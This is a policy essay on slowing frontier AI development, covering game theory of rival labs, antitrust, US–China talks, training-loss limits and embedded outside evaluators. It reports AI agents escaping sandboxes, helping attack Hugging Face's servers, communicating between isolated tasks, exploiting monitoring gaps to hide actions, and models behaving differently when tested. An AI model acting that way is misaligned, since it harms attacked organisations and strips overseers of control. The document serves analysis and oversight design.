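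The argument is persuasive for the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but much less so for those at OpenAI, whose agents kept escaping after it had strengthened its defences. A sandbox that holds one model may fail to hold a more capable successor. The models' behaviour also mattered. Some kept attacking despite signs that they should stop, and a better sandbox would contain that behaviour without correcting it.

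Better engineering also takes time. If executives ignored warnings because they were in a hurry, the pace caused some of the engineering failures. The *Times* report at least strengthens the case for an outside inspector whose warnings executives could not ignore. It does less to justify slowing down companies that have their tests under control.

### Who would gain from the rules

When he was the White House's AI czar, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

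People far from the administration make similar accusations. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. They would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing practices Anthropic already has, and Karpf expects the company to revise them if they ever hinder it. The main bills spare small newcomers. Their costs would fall mostly on companies that had grown large enough to challenge the leaders, which is also when those companies' models might become dangerous.

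Companies can also profit from the warnings themselves, because saying that a product could overpower humanity makes it sound extremely capable. In the leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning alone is weak evidence of a publicity campaign. Karpf argues more convincingly that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Sam Altman did put off OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

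A shared limit might also save the leading companies money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, companies might welcome an excuse to spend less, provided that their rivals did the same. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit in which customers claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for it. The plaintiffs will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, which requires much more than chief executives praising each other's ideas in public.

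Makers of open-weight models could lose the most. Sacks, who supports these models, argued in August 2025 that their spread "blunts monopolistic tendencies" (Fortune, 2025). A law that required developers to monitor and withdraw models above a certain level of capability would keep the most capable open-weight models off the market, and companies that sell closed models would face less competition. The best reply is that a dangerous model is hardest to deal with when nobody can recall it, so a rule that treats open and closed models alike might not be safe. That could justify the law, but companies that sell closed models would still have the same commercial advantage.

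Some opponents of regulation have a stake in the outcome. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and found that such posts rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to spread them, including that of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of those groups. Johnston chose accounts that were already spreading these attacks, so his results show who was loudest but do not prove coordination. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, and some critics on the left who dismissed the safety fears as industry hype.

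Both camps stand to gain, so their motives don't show who is right. Those motives are a good reason to discount claims that only the company making them can check, such as Anthropic's account of how fast its own research is moving. They matter much less for the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim and outside investigators also documented.

### Who would hold the power to block a model

Koopman and Frazier object that a pause "rations progress through politics". Whoever can approve or forbid a model can also reward friends and punish critics, and the government's treatment of Anthropic makes this plausible. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June. The Pentagon also blacklisted the company, though a court later struck down the blacklisting, as Faegre Drinker reported in September. A licensing law would give officials similar power over every new frontier model.

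A private agreement could put the same power in the hands of a few companies. Some critics of the administration agree with Sacks's warning about a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and proposes a way to organise safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Karpf wants the government to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who believes the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

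But the government took Anthropic's models away in June without a licensing law. A law could limit officials to named risks, as Amodei proposed in his June essay, and give companies a quick appeal to a judge. The court's decision on the blacklisting suggests that judges can restrain officials who overreach. But judges may act slowly, and a hostile administration could still interpret a vague risk broadly, so the law's wording would matter a great deal. If nobody outside the companies can block a model, a few executives will decide for everyone which systems are safe enough to build.

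### Too weak to fear or too valuable to delay

Trump and Zitron both dismiss the most alarming predictions, for nearly opposite reasons. Zitron doubts that AI can do the things Coxon fears, and calls self-improving AI "still-theoretical". If he is right, society would lose little progress by slowing down. Trump believes that AI will transform the world and that the country that leads in it will win. If AI is that powerful, it is hard to be sure that it poses no serious danger.

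Sacks has a more consistent position. In 2025 he expected many companies to build specialised AI products on top of general models, with no single superintelligence capturing all the value. AI could then be very useful without any one system becoming powerful enough to take over. The July attack is a problem for both him and Zitron. Software that can break into a real company's servers is not weak, and the agents caused trouble without being a single superintelligence, though the attack does not show that AI could disempower humanity.

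Some sceptics would like limits on AI but doubt they would work. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that he had been inclined to see the calls for a slowdown as "purely performative". He then decided that the companies' sincerity hardly mattered, because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going.

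## Whether a slowdown would hold among rival companies and countries

Strand told TechRadar he had doubts because slowing down only works if each side believes the other will too. Several heads of AI companies have said much the same about their rivals. An example shows why companies that would all like to slow down might keep racing, and what inspections and penalties could change.

### Two developers and a choice

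Suppose two developers, A and B, have about equally advanced AI, and each must decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for each developer, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two rival developers would both prefer a joint slowdown, because they get time to make their models safer and neither falls behind the other. Slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a developer, since it loses customers and a less careful rival builds the dangerous system anyway. If both are already racing, a developer that slows down alone lowers its score from 1 to 0, so both may keep racing even though they would prefer to slow down together.

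A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down gives A an expected score of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If A has four, and thinks each has an independent 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41 per cent, so A would race if one cheat is enough to spoil the slowdown.

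With these scores, inspections alone could solve the problem. Once A can see that B has slowed down, A has no reason to race, because it would score 2 by racing and 3 by slowing down too.

But a developer that raced alone might dominate the market, which could make that outcome worth 4 to it instead of 2. Racing would then be A's better choice whatever B did, so A would race even if inspectors proved that B had slowed down. B would face the same choice, and both would end up with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and avoiding it would require a penalty for racing as well as inspections.

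If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q* and the penalty is *F* points, racing scores on average 4 − *qF* against a slow rival and 1 − *qF* against a fast one. Slowing down is then better in both cases when *qF* is more than 1. The penalty has to exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and 10 points if they catch one in ten, which is far more than any other score in the example.

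Rivals can also punish cheating by going back to racing. If the scores are monthly, a developer that cheats in secret gains 1 point a month. Once its rival finds out and both race, the cheater loses 2 points a month compared with a joint slowdown, so three months of racing would cancel the gains from six months of cheating. The threat of racing deters less if six months is long enough to build a lead that nobody can close, as people who fear recursive self-improvement expect.

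According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. It suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

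### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI barred frontier models on its research clusters from any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to train smaller models first, test its safeguards on them and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

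Work could resume once it met new security rules, which required stronger sandboxes and better separation from the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

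Nolan reported that OpenAI had earlier pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, until it could build better controls. On 7 August the company determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It kept much of the work on Astra on hold but continued the training and tests that already met the new rules. This may well have been consistent with the pledge, since the purpose of a pause was to put better controls in place, but OpenAI alone decided when those controls were good enough.

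The second pause was broader and shorter. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot. The company would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a new run with better alignment. Work on its other models would resume after OpenAI had checked its fixes and tried harder to break them. To test the fixes, it had teams of agents try to escape from their own sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

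OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, at most 11 days after the pause began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

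No leading rival publicly matched either pause, and OpenAI hadn't made its pause conditional on rivals doing so. OpenAI was repairing its own systems, so a company that believed its sandboxes were sound had little reason to join. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can survive stopping some of its most valuable work for a week or two, but they do little to show that it would stay stopped while a rival overtook it.

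### Anthropic's changed promise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to *What's Happening Now*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, the company instead committed to being transparent and matching rivals' safety efforts, which left it much less constrained.

Matching rivals makes sense for a company that fears slowing down alone. But if every company promises only to match the others, they could all slow down or all keep racing without breaking their promises.

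In a statement published on 18 November, around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety called the firm "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

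Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay of 30 November, though he did not present it as an answer to the statement. He argued that Anthropic reduces overall risk by starting a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

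Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race as well. He pointed out that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei partly agrees, but thinks an example has more effect when the leading company sets it.

His best evidence is Anthropic's decision that autumn to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

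Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it a larger sacrifice than repairing a broken sandbox, but it also suggests that no company can delay for long on its own. Anthropic might lose its place among the leaders if it delayed for six months, and the February decision removed the promise that might have required such a delay.

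### Why an agreement might be illegal

Companies could reduce that risk by promising one another to slow down, but the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, may forbid it. The act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better models looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to limit output, because customers get a worse product while the companies save the money they would have spent on competing.

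Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

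A company can legally slow down by itself, and rivals can lobby together for a law. The legal risk begins when they discuss how fast each of them will go. Kaplan describes the "common limits" suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist as limits that labs could adopt individually, which would carry less legal risk than a joint pledge. But if the companies settled on those limits in a meeting, a court might still find that they had made an agreement.

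On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

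Altman is right about much of that work, since companies can publish safety research, disclose incidents and let inspectors in without agreeing with each other on anything. A shared ceiling on training would require agreement, and only that ceiling would solve the coordination problem.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which discussions the government was likely to tolerate. But it would not stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did, and only Congress could reliably protect companies from such lawsuits. A loosely written exemption could also shield ordinary collusion over prices or release dates.

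A legal duty to slow down would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require a slowdown and set it up quickly. The group, which forecasts AI progress, proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. If the government chose to impose such a requirement, it would deal with American companies but not with China.

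### Whether the United States would lose its lead

Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. A delay that long would use up the whole lead if only the United States slowed down and Chinese developers kept their pace. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

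This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the two countries' progress is linked. Chinese developers have learned from American models, in some cases by training on their output, so slower American progress could slow them as well. They also need advanced chips, and have used Nvidia's in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for many of these arrangements. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, would expect to wait a year or more between major releases if it lost this access entirely, twice as long as now.

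Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports including three chip measures, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, in the annual defence bill.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project finds this inadequate. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI capabilities research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

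Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. If a few extra months are enough, the United States could slow down without China's consent and stay ahead. If the research takes a decade, chip rules are unlikely to keep the United States ahead for that long, and a slowdown would need an agreement with China. Nobody has good evidence on how long it will take, but the companies were surprised by their own agents in 2026, which is a reason to doubt the shorter estimates.

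### Talks with Beijing

TechRadar reported that Beijing described the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would "serve no one's interests". Amodei had made this criticism easier, because his essay proposing cooperation also warned that a Chinese lead would put the whole world in grave danger.

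The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, he and Trump agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, according to Condon. The US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November they met again in Shenzhen, where Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, quoted in columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

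None of these announcements limits how fast either country may develop AI, but the incident channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it in July, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. If runaway American agents got into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could persuade it otherwise, but only if the American developer had noticed and told the US government.

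Tightening the chip rules makes this cooperation harder to pursue. The new rule on overseas data centres took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, and China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the United States wants a slowdown that keeps China in second place permanently, and they would gain little by joining one. But Washington could also offer to relax some of its controls in exchange for inspections, which it could not do if it had already given them up.

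Jordan Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that an agreement confined to friendly countries would not serve its purpose. Ryan notes that the nuclear age produced alliances and also a treaty and an inspection system designed for rivals. Rules for AI would need the same breadth, because inspectors have to see the places where the danger is, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Amodei's September plan, published after Ryan wrote, does include talks with authoritarian states.

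### What inspectors could check in another country

Large computing clusters are the easiest thing to check. If 100,000 advanced chips use about a kilowatt each, they need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Power lines and cooling equipment on that scale are visible from the air. Few companies can make the chips, so governments could also record where the chips go and later ask to see them.

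Even a complete count of the chips in a country would not show whether that country was keeping to a slowdown. A Chinese company can rent computers in Malaysia or the Gulf, so inspectors would have to know who uses a cluster as well as who owns it. They would also need to know what the cluster is used for, because the same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. Inspectors could learn more from records of the work or from monitoring devices attached to the chips, but a government would have to trust that these did not also reveal its military or commercial secrets.

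Better training methods would be much harder to detect. A researcher can develop one in small experiments and write it down in a few pages, and the company can then use it to train a more capable model on a cluster that inspectors have already approved. A company's internal use of its models is almost as hard to observe. From outside, a cluster running agents that improve the next model might look just like one running agents that write accounting software. Even with full access to the records, OpenAI took weeks to understand what agents on its own servers were doing, and a foreign inspector would have much less information.

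Ryan accepts that an agreement can fail because laboratories, like data centres, can do harmless and dangerous work with the same equipment. Countries negotiated for years over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He proposes starting to design inspections for AI early. For now, two rival governments could probably verify a limit on very large clusters, and perhaps on the largest training runs, but they would mostly have to trust each other to keep to a ban on self-improvement.

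### How to recognise a real slowdown

Companies need a common measure to compare themselves with one another, and pretraining loss is the leading candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist expects new transformative capabilities when loss falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68. He suggests milestones to meet before crossing a limit, such as having a successor to today's method of monitoring models through their written reasoning.

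However, the companies' loss figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that loss is an average per piece of text, and that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 125. Their losses per piece are 0.70 and 0.56. Only the second model would seem to have crossed a limit of 0.68, although it is no better than the first. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would fix this.

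Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite and it would comply with any limit. Inspectors would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data. Kaplan worries that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

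Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could stop a less capable model before a more capable one, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on a capability index. He wants companies to also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's first pause would not have shown up in pretraining loss, because it stopped only reinforcement learning. Even if OpenAI had also stopped pretraining for those two weeks, its loss would have ended up only about 0.006 higher, at the recent rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated. That difference is too small to see in a chart of 13 models. A slowdown would have to last for months before outsiders could see it in the results, so at first they would have to rely on inspectors.

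A slowdown would also have to slow the research itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposed wait in a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, a 60-day wait before using each new AI model for research delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers carried on with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but they are more realistic than adding up the waits, as Häggström did.

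Under a limit on training, companies could still stockpile better methods to use once it ended. Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit, because the time gained has value even if some of it is lost later. But they also want an independent referee and restrictions on research into better pretraining methods.

Convincing evidence of a slowdown would start with a company that could train a better model but held back at a limit it had announced beforehand. An outside inspector would confirm that the company had not moved the work to another stage of training or to rented computers abroad, and its closest rival would be holding back too. Anthropic's delay only partly meets the first condition, because the company has not published the exact standard it is waiting to meet. If Anthropic postponed again in January while OpenAI went ahead with a larger model, Anthropic would show more restraint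 than either company did in 2026.

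## Whether outside evaluators can see enough and stay independent

An outside inspector would need to see much more than a finished model to confirm that a company was holding back development, or to catch the next escape early. Until 2026, most third-party evaluators saw little more than that. Developers let them send tasks to a model through an API like the one paying customers use, and they judged the model by what it did.

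METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Twelve days later, OpenAI started the test run in which agents running on Sol helped attack Hugging Face. Much of what went wrong was outside the model METR had tested.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. The worst failures may happen while the company is still using the model internally, when a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model that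 can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently the rest of the time.

Published figures about those procedures can mislead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported monitoring all but 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' activity. But the monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the July attack. Outsiders who saw only the percentage would have found it reassuring, while someone inside the company could have asked what it left out.

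Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. They can test the live monitoring, try to break out of the sandboxes the company uses, read the incident logs and question the engineers. A company could instead build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the copy might soon be out of date because the company constantly changes those systems.

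Working on site can also be more secure. Remote evaluators need credentials that an attacker could steal. Attackers stole one of METR's this year, though it gave access only to public models and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators can work on the company's own computers, so fewer secrets leave the company. But they also learn more secrets, some by accident, and could take them to a competitor.

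### Seven choices about how to run an assessment

Most of the authors of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They published the paper in September, after Amodei and Altman had each promised to admit embedded evaluators. It covers seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
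|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
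| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or the government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government for the worst unresolved cases |

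The three areas of study all concern a company's own use of AI, which outsiders have almost no other way to examine. For monitoring, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check how much activity the monitors cover, how accurate the monitors are, and whether an alarm reaches the right person in time. Companies may have neglected the last check most. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and in June OpenAI's alarm worked but its staff let the run continue.

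On security, evaluators would attack the sandboxes and check whether agents have more credentials, data or computing power than their tasks need. On alignment, they would study how a model behaves from training onward.

Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could ask for anything else, and a developer that refused would have to explain why. In one METR study, monitors caught an average of 80 per cent of bad behaviour when they could see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, up from 52 per cent when they saw only its actions.

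Continuous access matters because companies keep changing their monitoring, so a finding can soon become outdated. Where a company cannot yet offer continuous access, the authors would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap.

The quarterly reports would include the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not acted on. The developer would see each report before publication and could redact sensitive information within narrow limits. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan listing the recommendations it would adopt.

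The paper mentions exit clauses as one option for easing companies' fears about their reputation. Such clauses would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out, which would undermine these reports because the companies most likely to withdraw are those with something to hide.

### Inspectors with legal powers

When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, he pointed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators and bank supervisors have similar working arrangements but very different powers. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. US nuclear plants must give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The agencies that employ these examiners and inspectors can fine a company,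 order changes and, as a last resort, shut down a bank or a reactor.

International nuclear inspectors have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors can visit only agreed "strategic points" in the facilities a country has declared. Each inspector needs the country's approval, and its representatives may accompany them. But a treaty obliges the country to let inspectors in, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR also cannot compel anyone to hand over a document or fix a fault.

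### What evaluators had done by November

In March 2026, METR conducted the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and let some METR staff see a redacted version (METR 2026). It published more detail in May, but that account does not mention testing what happened after a monitoring system raised an alarm.

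METR was carrying out a broader review at about the same time. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. These four competitors were willing to show an outsider models they had not released, but METR did not have comparable access to their internal systems.

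In July and August, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, though they had planned for two. OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they asked for a fuller set when the first had gaps. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

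The outside evaluators' remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they could explain what the agents did much better than why the company had failed to stop them. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, but it let the evaluators publish a finding about the agents' motives that contradicted its first account.

METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer and published the results in the autumn as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). One person from each organisation spent three weeks on the review, starting on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several weaknesses that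 could in principle have let agents avoid oversight, and described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI.

The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and excluded the changes OpenAI was already making. The public learned of the weaknesses on 22 October, ten weeks after the reviewers finished.

The March pilot, the six-day investigation and the monitoring review took about 13 person-weeks in total. In that time, the evaluators found faults that two leading companies had missed, but it was far too little time to show that no others remained.

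*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw plenty of evidence but could publish little of it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

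That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and it would also help with pacing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot weigh those interpretations themselves, so they mostly have to trust METR's estimate of how much the company had sped up.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported.

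Anthropic is working with two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. They have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would bring in people with first-hand experience of an attack by AI agents.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

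Two of the agreements show how much the scope varies:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. It will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors, during training, testing and internal use.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI itself uses to look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

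OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal in computer security, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers exploit it. But without a firm deadline, a company could keep an embarrassing finding quiet for as long as the repair took.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's terms, which they thought fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He accepted that the programme plausibly met the company's commitments under the White House Accord, but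 thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards fulfilling that pledge.

METR, the main evaluator at both companies, does not depend on them for income. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's standard policy. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

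Evaluators can depend on a company for access as well as money. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one, partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. An evaluator that studies frontier models has a lot to lose if a developer withdraws access. The developer would not have to threaten this, since both sides know it can invite a different evaluator next time.

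METR's conduct so far is evidence that it doesn't soften its findings to keep its access. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised the evidence in part of an Anthropic risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, promised to publish another review if the revision changed its opinion, and released both versions of its own review and explained the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But none of METR's findings had threatened the release of a valuable model, so nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if one did.

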